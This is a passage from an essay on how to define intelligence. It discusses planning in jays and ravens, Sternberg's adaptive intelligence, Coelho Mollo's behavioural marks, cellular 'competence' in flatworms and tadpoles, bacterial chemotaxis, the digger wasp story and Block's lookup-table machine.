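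Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, offer a third explanation, which revives the idea about hunger. Clayton also worked on the original experiments. In the model, a simulated jay that is hungry for a food gradually becomes more inclined to hide that food in the places around it. A jay that gets no breakfast in a room therefore becomes more likely to hide food there in the evening. The rule also seems to explain the second experiment, because a jay that is full of peanuts can still be hungry for kibble.

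Brea and colleagues compared this model with one that explicitly plans by replaying past events, using 28 published experiments on food-hiding birds. The planning model did no better. With as many simulated birds as real ones, the simpler model reproduced the significance of the main statistical tests in about half of the experiments, and with ten times as many birds in 85 to 90 per cent. However, Brea and colleagues adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment, and no single group of settings captured the large differences between experiments. The model shows only that jays could manage without foresight.

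### Ravens, tools and tokens

Since jays hide food by nature, a better test might use activities that the animal has no inherited tendency to perform. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) chose two activities that ravens don't normally engage in. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each activity.

In the tool task, the ravens learned in five trials that a particular stone opened a box containing a reward. The next day they saw the box again, without the stone, and then watched it being taken away. An hour later, in a different place, they could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The box was brought back fifteen minutes later. In the bartering task, a token that the ravens could exchange for food replaced the stone, and a person who would accept the token replaced the box.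 The ravens had 35 training trials with the token.

Kabadayi and Osvath varied the delay and what else was on the tray. These are the numbers of times that the birds chose the useful object:

| Experiment | Delay before use | Immediate food on the tray? | Chose the tool | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
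| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 4 | Shorter | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

In the first experiment, the birds exchanged only 111 of the 143 tokens they had chosen. One female dropped out of the later tool experiments because she had invented a way to open the box without the stone.

The third experiment is closest to the choice between 10 units and 100. The food on the tray was good, but the reward in the box was better. When the tray held no tool or token, the ravens took the food every time. When it held one, they passed up the food in nearly three quarters of the trials. In the fourth experiment, the better reward was nearer in time and space, and they passed up the food in every trial. Discounting predicts this, since a shorter delay makes the later reward worth more.

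Kabadayi and Osvath argue that habit can't explain these results. All the birds chose the useful object the first time they faced each task, before they had experienced the delay. If the object had become attractive in itself, they should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay.

*What can associative learning do for planning?* disputes the first point with simulations of the raven experiments and of a similar study of great apes. In training, the right objects had repeatedly led to food and the others had not. By the first test, a simulated animal that learns only by association already values the tool and the token highly and the other objects little, so it chooses correctly without considering the future. The simulations also reproduced the difference between the ravens' results and the apes'. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans kept an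 object to exchange later, acknowledges that its own results could have the same explanation. The apes might have picked the object because it had earned them rewards before, and then exchanged it out of habit once a person appeared.

The effect of the delay is harder to explain by association, but at least one such explanation is possible. In the fourth experiment, the ravens walked past the box or the person on their way to the tray. Seeing the box or person just beforehand could have made the tool or token more attractive, even if the birds did not estimate how long they would have to wait.

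A better experiment would train a raven to use the stone, then let it watch somebody replace the food in the box with gravel. If the raven foresees what the stone will get it, it should stop choosing the stone at once. If training has just made the stone attractive, the raven should keep choosing it until it has opened the box a few times and found no food. Foresight would then affect the raven's behaviour, so a purely behavioural definition could take account of it. The experiments so far show that ravens and some jays act in ways that suit later needs, but not whether the birds foresee those needs.

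### Whose future?

So far, the system making the sacrifice has also been the one that benefits. Robert Sternberg thinks that intelligence must also serve other people and future generations. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019), he treats adaptation as the core of intelligence, in the fitness sense of the survival of a species or a line of genes. Yet people with high scores on intelligence tests have helped to build nuclear weapons and to create air pollution that is linked to about 4.2 million deaths a year. Average IQ rose by 30 points during the twentieth century, while humanity became more dangerous to itself. Sternberg concludes that the tests measure something other than *adaptive intelligence*, his term for intelligence as adaptation.

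Judging intelligence by survival alone would favour cockroaches, and Legg and Hutter make the same point about bacteria. Sternberg therefore also counts the ability to change an environment or find a new one. People can do much more of this than cockroaches can, though often with bad results.

*Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), an article in which Sternberg applies the theory to education, gives the example of an employee who devises an industrial process. It makes money for the company and earns the employee a raise and a promotion, but it pollutes the environment. Sternberg grants that the employee acted intelligently in the short term and as an individual, but the employee was not *adaptively* intelligent because the process harms the common good.

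The example combines two failings. One is short-sightedness, which discounting can describe. If the pollution will ruin the employee's own health in twenty years, a more patient employee might not go ahead. The other is disregard for harm to other people, which patience does not correct. Suppose the process is worth 10 units to the employee and does 100 units of damage, of which 1 falls on the employee and 99 on other people. Even an employee who cares about the future as much as the present comes out 9 units ahead, so the process is a mistake only if the damage to other people counts.

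Sternberg's book *Adaptive Intelligence* has the same difficulty with the tragedy of the commons. Farmers who share a pasture each let their cattle eat more than their fair share, until no grass is left. Sternberg blames this on a flaw in their intelligence, a failure to look at the long term. But a farmer may see the ruin coming and still graze too many cattle, because the farmers have no enforceable agreement to limit grazing and the grass will disappear anyway if the others don't hold back.

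The obvious objection is that Sternberg has put ethics into what should be a definition of an ability. We don't normally think a fraudster is less clever because he is dishonest. Funke (2021), in *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems*, is sympathetic to Sternberg and also wants to add an ethical dimension to intelligence. But he regards all intelligence as adaptive, and quotes Dostoyevsky's remark that acting intelligently takes "something more than intelligence". He suggests that this could be values and wisdom, which comes close to conceding that ethics is separate from intelligence.

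Sternberg anticipates the objection and replies that ordinary intelligence tests already depend on values, because psychologists check them against school grades and professional success, which matter more in some cultures than in others. He asks why preventing the destruction of the species should be a question of values when the decision to test people on number series isn't. He also argues that survival is a biological standard common to all cultures, whereas the usual tests reflect the preferences of Western societies.

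The first reply is partly right, because somebody has to decide which abilities are worth testing, and that decision is never neutral. But in Sternberg's theory, whether each act counts as intelligent also depends on values. On a test, by contrast, a person can think a number series is a complete waste of time and still get full marks for solving it.

The second reply is weaker. Sternberg claims that evolutionary biologists pay little attention to individuals, but natural selection works largely through differences in how well individuals survive and reproduce. A trait can spread because it helps those who have it, even if it harms the species, much as overgrazing spreads among the farmers. So it doesn't follow from biology that the employee should put humanity first. Later versions of the theory also rely openly on ethics. The 2021 article bases wisdom on "positive ethical values", and *Criterion-Referenced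 Assessment of Intelligence as Adaptation to the Environment* describes adaptive intelligence as helping to make the world a better place.

Sternberg had earlier tried a compromise in which wisdom was one part of intelligence, alongside analytical, creative and practical skills. He came to find this unsatisfactory because someone who designed a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and made sure it worked, would still score highly overall. But the high score may be right, because anyone trying to stop the designer needs to know how capable the designer is, and lowering scores for bad aims would hide this.

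Sternberg's theory is about people, but it would have odd results if applied to machines. A thermostat connected to a coal furnace would be less adaptively intelligent than an identical one connected to a heat pump, even though both responded to the room in the same way.

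## How general and flexible must behaviour be to count as intelligent?

An engineer can add a few lines of code that let a thermostat learn how leaky a house is or plan around a weather forecast, but neither addition lets it do a second job. This narrowness is probably the main reason people hesitate to call such devices intelligent. A definition could exclude them by requiring success in many tasks and circumstances, but it would then need to specify roughly how many, and how different they must be.

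Coelho Mollo, whose exclusion of single-task systems came up earlier as one reply to the thermostat, has worked this idea out in detail. He admits that he is tempted to drop the word "intelligence" from science altogether, since researchers have spent a century arguing about what it means. He keeps it because he thinks that it can still do useful work if it meets five requirements:

- *Species-neutrality.* The notion should not favour one species in advance. People have often used language, chess or formal logic as the test, which are things that humans happen to do well.
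- *Origin-neutrality.* It should not favour systems that evolved over systems that somebody designed, or the reverse.
- *Multiple realisability.* It should allow different mechanisms to produce intelligence. Coelho Mollo would give this up if research showed that only one kind of mechanism can.
- *Epistemic distinctiveness.* It should add something to scientific explanations that related notions, such as cognition and rationality, don't already supply.
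- *Responsiveness to scientific practice.* It should refine the way scientists already use the word. It can't simply adopt all their definitions, because these conflict.

He characterises intelligence by behaviour alone to stay neutral about species, origin and mechanism. He later appeals to distinctiveness to exclude simple systems.

### Four marks, shown often enough

Coelho Mollo finds more agreement among existing definitions than their authors usually notice. Four features keep coming up, and he turns each into a description of behaviour. An intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, often enough,

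- *general*, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- *flexible*, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are changed, new or uncertain;
- *goal-directed*, or appropriate given the goals that the system plausibly has;
- *adaptive*, in the learning sense, so that it changes appropriately in the light of earlier interactions with the world.

Generality and flexibility are easy to confuse. An animal with fifty inherited reflexes, each suited to a different danger, would be fairly general but not flexible, because it would have no response to a fifty-first. A dog that finds a new way home when the usual path floods is flexible, even if it does nothing else well.

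The words "often enough" exclude lucky successes. They also make the characterisation vague, as Coelho Mollo accepts, because nobody can fix in advance how often is enough. He is not looking for a strict definition, so a few odd cases don't trouble him. (He deals in the same way with the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that has a stored reply to everything.)

Generality and flexibility also come in degrees. On the *threshold view*, which Coelho Mollo holds and calls conservative, behaviour with too little of them doesn't count as intelligent, although the minimum is vague. On the *liberal view*, which Albus accepted for the thermostat, there is no minimum.

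### The argument that "slightly intelligent" adds nothing

Coelho Mollo's case against the liberal view depends on how else scientists can describe simple systems. Cognitive scientists use "cognition" broadly, to cover perception, habits, inborn biases and simple forms of learning as well as reasoning and planning. Some researchers think that cognition always involves internal representations, which are states that stand for things outside the system. Others think that any organism that maintains itself and its boundary with the world has cognition, including bacteria.

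Anyone who wants to describe the inner workings of a bacterium or a plant may already be able to call it cognitive, and Coelho Mollo argues that calling it slightly intelligent as well adds little. Someone who counts such organisms as intelligent could reply that slight and great intelligence differ in important ways, and could name several levels. Coelho Mollo answers that this only restates the threshold in other words.

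This argument is weaker when applied to the thermostat. Coelho Mollo was thinking of bacteria, fungi and plants, whereas Albus's liberal view started with machines. A thermostat doesn't maintain itself. Its internal states do represent temperatures, but many theorists exclude representations whose meaning comes from someone else's purposes, and Coelho Mollo uses this exclusion when he suggests that the chess computer Deep Blue is probably not cognitive. If thermostats aren't cognitive either, then calling them "slightly intelligent" adds to what scientists have already said about them. Coelho Mollo would have to exclude the thermostat directly, on the ground that it does only one thing.

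A liberal can also question the assumption that a word is useful only if it divides things into two groups. "Temperature", unlike "hot", implies no threshold, yet physicists find it useful even for describing cold things such as ice. If intelligence were a quantity that researchers could measure, low values would also be worth reporting. The liberal view is therefore most convincing when it includes a scale for measuring intelligence.

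### Flatworms, tadpoles and the liberal view

Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, define intelligence as competence in navigating a space, by which they mean any collection of states with some measure of how far apart the states are. Examples include ordinary three-dimensional space, the possible shapes of a body, and the possible patterns of activity among an organism's genes. Fields and Levin like William James's description of intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", and look for systems that reach the same state by unusual routes.

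When experimenters put planarian flatworms in a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that let potassium in and out of cells, the worms' heads quickly degenerated. The remaining tails then grew new heads that could tolerate barium. Only a handful of genes had changed their activity. Planarians don't meet barium in the wild, so they can't have evolved a specific response to it, and their cells don't multiply fast enough to have found the right genes by trial and error. Nobody knows how the cells find them. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may treat barium as an instance of a more familiar problem, such as overexcited nerves.

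Another example is the tadpole, whose eyes, jaws and other organs move to new positions as it becomes a frog. When experimenters made tadpoles with scrambled faces, the organs took new paths, sometimes overshot and came back, and formed a largely normal frog's face. This shows that the organs don't simply travel a fixed distance in a fixed direction. In newts, several cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule. If experimenters make the cells very large, a single cell bends around to form a tube of the same diameter.

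By Coelho Mollo's criteria, these processes look goal-directed and more flexible than a thermostat. He could object that they aren't behaviour, since he uses the word only for what a system overtly does. Fields and Levin deliberately use it for any movement through a space of states. Their usage is open to Taylor's objection to the cyberneticists, that everything behaves if behaviour is defined broadly enough.

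Their main argument for being so inclusive is that biology has no step at which intelligence could have suddenly appeared. They place people, moths, bacteria and magnets that pull towards each other on one continuum. They also think people are biased observers. Human senses face outwards, so people readily recognise intelligence in medium-sized things that move around. *Bioelectric networks* illustrates the bias by imagining a person with a sort of tongue in the bloodstream, who would naturally admire the clever things the liver and kidneys do.

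Comparative psychologists have traditionally guarded against overestimating animal intelligence by following Morgan's canon, a nineteenth-century rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental ability when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Fields and Levin reject the canon because it systematically leads researchers to underestimate intelligence. They instead treat every claim about a system's goals or competence as an engineering claim, which researchers should judge by how much it helps them predict and control the system. This standard is fair, and it also limits how freely researchers can attribute intelligence, since calling a magnet intelligent tells them nothing new about where it will go.

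The standard also makes it reasonable to ask what research the liberal view has made possible, and the best example again concerns flatworms. Planarian cells communicate by electrical signals. When experimenters temporarily disrupted this communication, without editing any genes, the worms regenerated heads shaped like those of other planarian species, separated from their own by at least 100 million years of evolution. Other interventions permanently changed how many heads the tissue grew. Fields and Levin think of this as changing what the cells are aiming for, much as someone can change a thermostat's setting without rewiring it.

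Most of the rest is research that has yet to be done. They propose to test whether the organs in a tadpole's face search for their positions by the same method as bacteria, to build small insulin-delivery devices modelled on simple robots, and to train tissues with rewards instead of adjusting them molecule by molecule. They note that Pavlov trained animals' organs as well as the animals themselves.

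Much of this research needs the idea that cells have goals, but it may not need the word "intelligence". An engineer can describe and change a thermostat's set point without deciding whether the thermostat is intelligent. The word matters more to a proposal in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. Levin (2022) gives the example of a dog on the wrong side of a fence, which has to make the same kind of detour as the walker who needed a bridge. He suggests estimating a system's intelligence by how well it avoids getting stuck in such places, whatever space it is moving through. Such a scale would let researchers compare a dog with a regenerating limb. Fields and Levin say that a formal measure could be developed along these lines, but they don't supply one, so the liberal view still lacks a way to measure intelligence.

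### A bacterium with a running total

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a useful test for both views because biologists know in some detail how it finds food. It swims in a roughly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a more or less random direction. It is too small to steer towards food directly, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so it swims for longer towards food than away from it.

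To notice a rise, the bacterium has to compare the present with the recent past. *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) explains how. The bacterium has a set point, its normal tendency to tumble. Small chemical tags called methyl groups, attached to its receptors, store a running total of the gap between its actual tendency and the set point. One enzyme adds the tags and another removes them (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008, *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*).

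A much simplified model shows the effect:

tumbling tendency = methyl total − nutrient level

rate of change of methyl total = 0.5 × (set point − tumbling tendency)

Suppose the set point is 10 and the nutrient is steady at 5, so the methyl total is 15 and the tendency to tumble is 10. If the nutrient suddenly rises to 8, the tendency drops to 7 and the bacterium swims straight for longer. The methyl total then climbs, and after five minutes the tendency is back within 0.25 of 10. The bacterium has adapted to the higher nutrient level and can respond to the next change.

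This is the same mechanism as the thermostat with the running total, built from proteins. Here too, the total lags behind a steady change. If the nutrient in the model rises by 1 unit a minute, the tendency to turn settles at 8 instead of 10, and if the nutrient falls at that rate, it settles at 12. A real bacterium turns long before its tendency could settle, but the tendency moves in the same direction. The lag was a defect in the house, but the bacterium uses it to find food.

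Yi, Huang and colleagues first identified this as integral control in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000). Earlier experiments had shown that the tumbling tendency returns precisely to normal even after large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved. Yi and colleagues showed that an existing model of the bacterium already contained integral control in its structure, and argued that some form of it is necessary for such reliable recovery. The thermostat's running total made it reliable in the same way.

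Biologists call the recovery "adaptation", but it is very modest, because the methyl total retains nothing about a rich patch once the bacterium has been in a poor one for a while. The essay *What is intelligence?* argues that an intelligent system should recognise conditions it has met before, whereas a merely adaptive one has to adjust to them afresh.

The bacterium's goal is also less obvious than the thermostat's. A thermostat regulates the temperature, which is what its owner wants to control, but *E. coli* regulates how often it tumbles and reaches food as a result. Somebody who looked only at what it holds steady would conclude that its goal was to tumble at a normal rate.

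### A slime mould on a bridge

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no nervous system. It can grow large enough to see, and it creeps about in search of food. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes an experiment by Boisseau and colleagues in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge of agar jelly once a day to reach food. The bridge was plain for some slime moulds and contained quinine for others. Quinine is a bitter substance that slime moulds avoid, and it slows them down but does not stop them permanently.

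The slime moulds on quinine bridges clearly avoided the quinine at first but gradually stopped doing so over five days, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research. This is habituation, one of the simplest kinds of learning, in which an organism responds less and less to something it meets repeatedly.

Boisseau and colleagues tested whether slime moulds that had habituated to quinine were just worn out or had become less sensitive to chemicals in general. They used caffeine, which slime moulds also avoid. Those habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and those habituated to caffeine still avoided quinine. In a later experiment, a habituated slime mould kept its learned response after it fused with a genetically identical one.

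The slime mould therefore does better than *E. coli* on the adaptive mark. What it retains is specific to one substance and lasts from one day to the next. It also finds food in more than one kind of setting. Fields and Levin mention that a slime mould in a maze first spreads through every passage, then withdraws from all but the shortest route between two pieces of food.

### The wasp and the cricket

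The digger wasp's nesting routine is the standard example of behaviour that looks intelligent but isn't. A female wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version she will repeat this indefinitely, and one experimenter made her do it forty times.

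Dennett retold this story over a period of thirty years. Fogel, whose definition of intelligence was one of the five in the earlier table, called the wasp's behaviour an automatic reflex and likened it to a calculator adding ten and ten. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the tale to its source and found that it had lost half of its evidence on the way. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879. He also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony saw through the trick after two or three attempts. Later observers had mixed results too:

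| Observer | Wasps | What happened when the prey moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of one species | Endless repetition in some colonies, two or three repetitions in another |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One American wasp | She dragged the prey straight in after 4 repetitions on two days and 7 on another |
| Baerends, 1941 | A species that hunts caterpillars | Up to 20 repetitions before the wasp changed her method |
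| Teschner, 1959 | A related species | No more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 wasps, up to 15 moves each | 12 repeated every time, 10 broke the pattern, 5 gave up looking, 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

Keijzer rightly concludes that endless repetition is not the rule, but some wasps do behave rigidly. Twelve of Brockmann's wasps inspected the burrow all fifteen times, compared with ten that changed their method. The popular story is wrong mainly because it generalises from some wasps to all of them, and from one step in one routine to everything wasps do.

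The wasps are much more impressive in other parts of the routine. Baerends studied a wasp that looks after several nests at once, at different stages. She visits a nest without any prey, apparently to check the larva and its remaining food, and the number of caterpillars she later brings depends on what she found. Baerends changed the contents of artificial plaster nests and showed that a single inspection affected the wasp's behaviour for the rest of that day and even the next.

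Teschner described a wasp on a steep sandy slope that failed six times to get hold of her caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle, held it above the entrance with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. The words "often enough" are meant to exclude a single success of this sort.

### Six cases compared

Coelho Mollo discusses only one of the cases in the next table, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The other judgements are inferences from his marks. The raven, a member of the crow family, is the one from the experiments on tools and tokens in the previous section.

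| System | General | Flexible | Goal-directed | Adaptive | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with running total | No. It has one task and one measurement | Slightly. It copes with weather and leaks, but not with reversed wiring | Arguably. It keeps a room at 20 degrees | Barely. Its total retains nothing from a past cold spell | No |
| *E. coli* | Slightly. It follows several chemicals in one way | Slightly. It works at very different concentrations | Arguably. It reaches food by regulating its tumbling | Barely. It adjusts within minutes and retains nothing for long | Probably not |
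| Slime mould | Slightly. It finds food across bridges and in mazes | Somewhat. It learns to cross a repellent | Yes. It gets to food | Yes. It stays used to quinine from day to day | Unclear |
| Digger wasp | Somewhat. She digs, hunts, and stocks and inspects nests | It varies. Some wasps change a failing method and others don't | Yes. She provides for a larva | Yes. What she finds in a nest affects later trips | Unclear, perhaps yes |
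| Deep Blue | No. It plays only chess | Within chess, very. Outside it, not at all | Yes. It tries to win | No. Its engineers made the improvements | No |
| Raven | Yes. It hides food, uses a tool and barters | Yes. One found her own way into the box | Yes. It gets the better reward | Yes. It learned to use the tool in five trials | Yes |

Coelho Mollo places Deep Blue below the threshold for intelligence, even though it was far better at chess than any raven is at anything comparable. He calls it rational within a narrow domain, because it chose winning moves, but holds that a system can be rational in this way without being intelligent. On the liberal view, Deep Blue is presumably either slightly intelligent or very intelligent about one thing.

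The table doesn't put the systems in a single order, because Coelho Mollo gives no rule for combining the marks. Great flexibility within one game might or might not make up for having no generality. If it did, Deep Blue would rank above the slime mould. Supporters of both views need such a rule, since a liberal who ranks systems from slightly to highly intelligent also has to combine the marks.

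### Who judges what is appropriate?

All four marks contain the word "appropriate", so applying them requires someone to judge what is appropriate. Fabre thought a wasp who kept inspecting her burrow was being stupid. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Some wasps also use the visit to turn round rather than to inspect the burrow, and parasites might have got in while the wasp was fetching her prey. Whether the same fifteen visits count as rigid or sensible therefore depends on whose interpretation we accept.

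Observers' expectations affect how they interpret behaviour even when they agree on the facts. Baerends and Teschner both found a mixture of fixed and variable behaviour in the wasps they studied. Baerends stressed the fixed behaviour, and Keijzer suspects he did so because it suited his theory of innate behaviour.

Coelho Mollo ties appropriateness to the goals that a system "plausibly possesses", and adds that it also depends on the system's needs and on what its body can do. This helps to prevent people from judging a wasp less intelligent for failing to do what a human would do. But we still have to decide which goals the system has. Suppose an experimenter releases a chemical that attracts *E. coli* but doesn't feed it. Following the chemical is appropriate if the bacterium's goal is to reach it, but wastes energy if the goal is to eat. The slime moulds that crossed the quinine were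 behaving appropriately because this quinine did them no lasting harm. If it had been a slow poison, the same learning would have been a mistake, even though they would have behaved the same way up to that point.

An experimenter can reduce the problem by choosing the goal and the measure of success before the test. This makes the result objective in one sense, but the experimenter can then easily miss behaviour that nobody foresaw. Lina Marcela Carmona of Columbia University, another of the neuroscientists whom Cashin-Garbutt and Kim interviewed, said that her mice often find a way of doing a task that she hadn't imagined. An experimenter who scored only the expected solution would count such a mouse as a failure.

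### When are two circumstances different?

A general system must handle a variety of circumstances, but how many it handles depends on how one counts them. If *E. coli* can follow two chemicals, each at a hundred distinguishable concentrations, it handles 200 circumstances. The ravens handled two, a tool task and a bartering task. By this count, the bacterium is a hundred times more general than the raven.

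The obvious correction is to count circumstances as different only if they call for different responses. The bacterium's 200 circumstances then shrink to about two, because it only has to tumble more or tumble less. The same rule treats a snowy roof and an open door as one circumstance for the thermostat, because both call for more heat. Unfortunately, it also makes Deep Blue extremely general, because chess positions call for a vast number of different moves.

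Coelho Mollo counts the kinds of task a system can do, and excludes Deep Blue because it can only play chess. But the count depends on how an observer divides up behaviour. An observer could credit a digger wasp with five tasks (digging, hunting, transporting, stocking and inspecting) or with the single task of providing for her young. A sceptic could also say that the ravens had only one task, since with both the tool and the token they had to pick an object that would later bring them food. Coelho Mollo accepts that nobody can settle such questions precisely or in advance, and wants researchers to judge case by case.

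How tasks are divided matters little at the extremes of the table. A thermostat has few tasks under any sensible division, and ravens do so many other things that counting two experiments as one task makes no difference. In the middle of the table, the division can decide the result. Whether the wasp is more general than the slime mould depends largely on how finely the observer has described what each does.

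### Where does the threshold come from?

Coelho Mollo says that researchers should put the threshold wherever it is most useful to science, and he gives very little weight to intuitions about which systems are intelligent. Other people's thresholds often seem to come from intuition. For example, the point about bacteria in *What is intelligence?* persuades only readers who are already sure that bacteria aren't intelligent. *What is intelligence?* also observes that people's standards depend on their expectations, so they would call a baby who played chess a genius and a dog that merely understood the rules a miracle.

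Alison Barth of Carnegie Mellon University, also in Cashin-Garbutt and Kim's collection, draws a clearer line than Coelho Mollo does. In her view, a cockroach that goes to eat something isn't behaving intelligently, but one that wants to eat, notices a person and stays away is. She requires a learned order of priority among competing signals, and she doesn't count a single-celled alga's swimming towards the light as intelligence. She gives no reason, however, why the line should fall there and not a little higher or lower.

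Usefulness is a difficult criterion because it varies with the researcher. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, report that most bacteria have several versions of the proteins that *E. coli* uses to follow chemicals, and so have more complex ways of doing it. The distinctions a microbiologist needs to compare these species all lie below Coelho Mollo's threshold, and those needed to compare ravens with apes all lie above it. The threshold is therefore useful mainly to people who want to compare very different systems. He designed the notion for them, but they have the least shared practice for deciding where the threshold should go.

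One way to make usefulness less a matter of taste would be to ask what people can predict from calling a system intelligent. If a raven can handle problems involving tools, bartering and hidden food, it seems reasonable to expect it to handle a fourth, new kind of problem. Deep Blue's victories gave no reason to expect that it could play draughts. On this approach, a system would be above the threshold if its success in some tasks were good evidence that it would succeed in different kinds of tasks. The thermostat and Deep Blue would fall below it without any appeal to intuition. The wasp might too, since a wasp that keeps track of several nests can still inspect an empty burrow fifteen times. Researchers would still have to decide which tasks are of a different kind. Even a raven's successes could predict less than people assume, and researchers would have to test this by giving the same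 birds many unrelated problems.

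## Can behaviour alone decide, or does the inner process matter?

The repairs considered so far add behavioural requirements, such as learning, planning or success at several kinds of task. They rule out the thermostat, which does too little. But a system might meet every requirement and still seem unintelligent because of how it does so. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined such a machine and concluded that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent.

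### A machine with a reply to everything

Block strengthened the Turing test before attacking it. The test relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, was so convincing that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a *sensible* reply without mentioning intelligence. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, since an intelligent person may be paralysed or pretend to be stupid. On the resulting definition, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

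His argument against this definition runs as follows:

1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. In principle, a large enough team could list every conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Block suggests that the team imagine the replies of one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha.
3. A simple machine could use the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three, and so on.
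4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
5. But it isn't intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the team.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He claims only that at least one process, looking up stored replies, isn't enough for intelligence. He would still call Martians intelligent if they talked and acted like people but reasoned by different methods. The argument applies to physical behaviour as well as typed conversation. If a robot's eyes sent it black-and-white dot pictures, it could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in an hour, and a team could list a sensible movement for each.

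The weakest step in Block's argument is the last, which credits the lookup machine's wit to its makers, because the same might seem true of every machine that people design. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would work out its own replies, whereas the lookup machine makes only puns that somebody on the team had already thought of. Yet he adds in a footnote that the lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any team, so his real reason is that its processing is too simple. He admits that he can't say what the missing "richness" consists of, but he doesn't have to, just as anyone could reject a definition of life that counted paper clips as alive without having a better one.

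Block also describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. Jones seems to be a genius, but the grandmasters are playing each other. This example supports Block less than he thinks, because a better behavioural test, such as a game against a single opponent, would expose Jones. The lookup machine is a harder case because no test within the hour would expose it.

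### The thermostat's opposite

An on/off thermostat is a lookup table with two entries, "cold, so heat on" and "warm, so heat off". Block's machine uses the same kind of process with vastly more entries. The thermostat's behaviour is too limited to seem intelligent, but the machine's is as rich as a person's, and only its process seems inadequate.

This is why the earlier repairs don't help. Block's machine would pass a test for learning. If the interrogator taught it the rules of an invented game, it would play badly at first and then improve, because the team would have listed conversations in which Aunt Bertha does the same. It could also set up a joke in its second sentence and finish it in its fortieth, and discuss cooking, chess and funerals. In conversation, at least, it would show all four of Coelho Mollo's marks of intelligent behaviour.

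### How long would the list be?

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers a conversation of only 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of sequences is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Most of the sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If each atom could store one sequence, every atom would be in use by the time conversations reached 20 words.

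Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour of conversation and suggests two ways to reduce the number. The machine could use Basic English, which has 850 words, or it could store a branching tree with one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's words multiply the possibilities. Neither reduces the number nearly enough. With 850 words, there would be enough atoms for conversations of 27 words instead of 20. If the interrogator types half of the 100 words in Choi's example, the tree still has 10²⁰⁰ branches.

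The machine is therefore physically impossible as far as anyone knows, though Block speculates that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit inside a head. Block's main reply is that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of what intelligence is has to be right about imaginary systems as well as real ones, and the number of atoms in the universe doesn't affect what the word means.

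Choi tries to strengthen the physical objection with arithmetic. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, so a finite book that lets its user solve any of them must contain a method, not just a list of answers. This is correct, but Block's machine only has to converse for an hour, and a person can type only finitely many problems in that time. Choi accepts that for a limited conversation the objection has to rest on the size of the list. Block defends the time limit by pointing out that no human could pass a five-hundred-year test either.

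The list would have to be so large that nothing in our universe could manage much sensible conversation by lookup alone, so such conversation is excellent evidence of a richer process. Block thinks this supports his view. He argues that if a certain internal structure explains why intelligent systems can reply sensibly, then intelligence is that structure and the replies are its effect. But his Martians complicate this argument, because he doubts that all intelligent systems share one kind of structure. If they don't, perhaps all they have in common is what they can do.

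### Does a contrived case matter?

Coelho Mollo replies that the machine would violate the laws of nature, and doubts that intuitions about such outlandish cases should carry much weight. This fits his aims, because he isn't offering a strict definition. Similarly, a doctor can still use fever as a sign of infection even if someone imagines a healthy patient with the same temperature.

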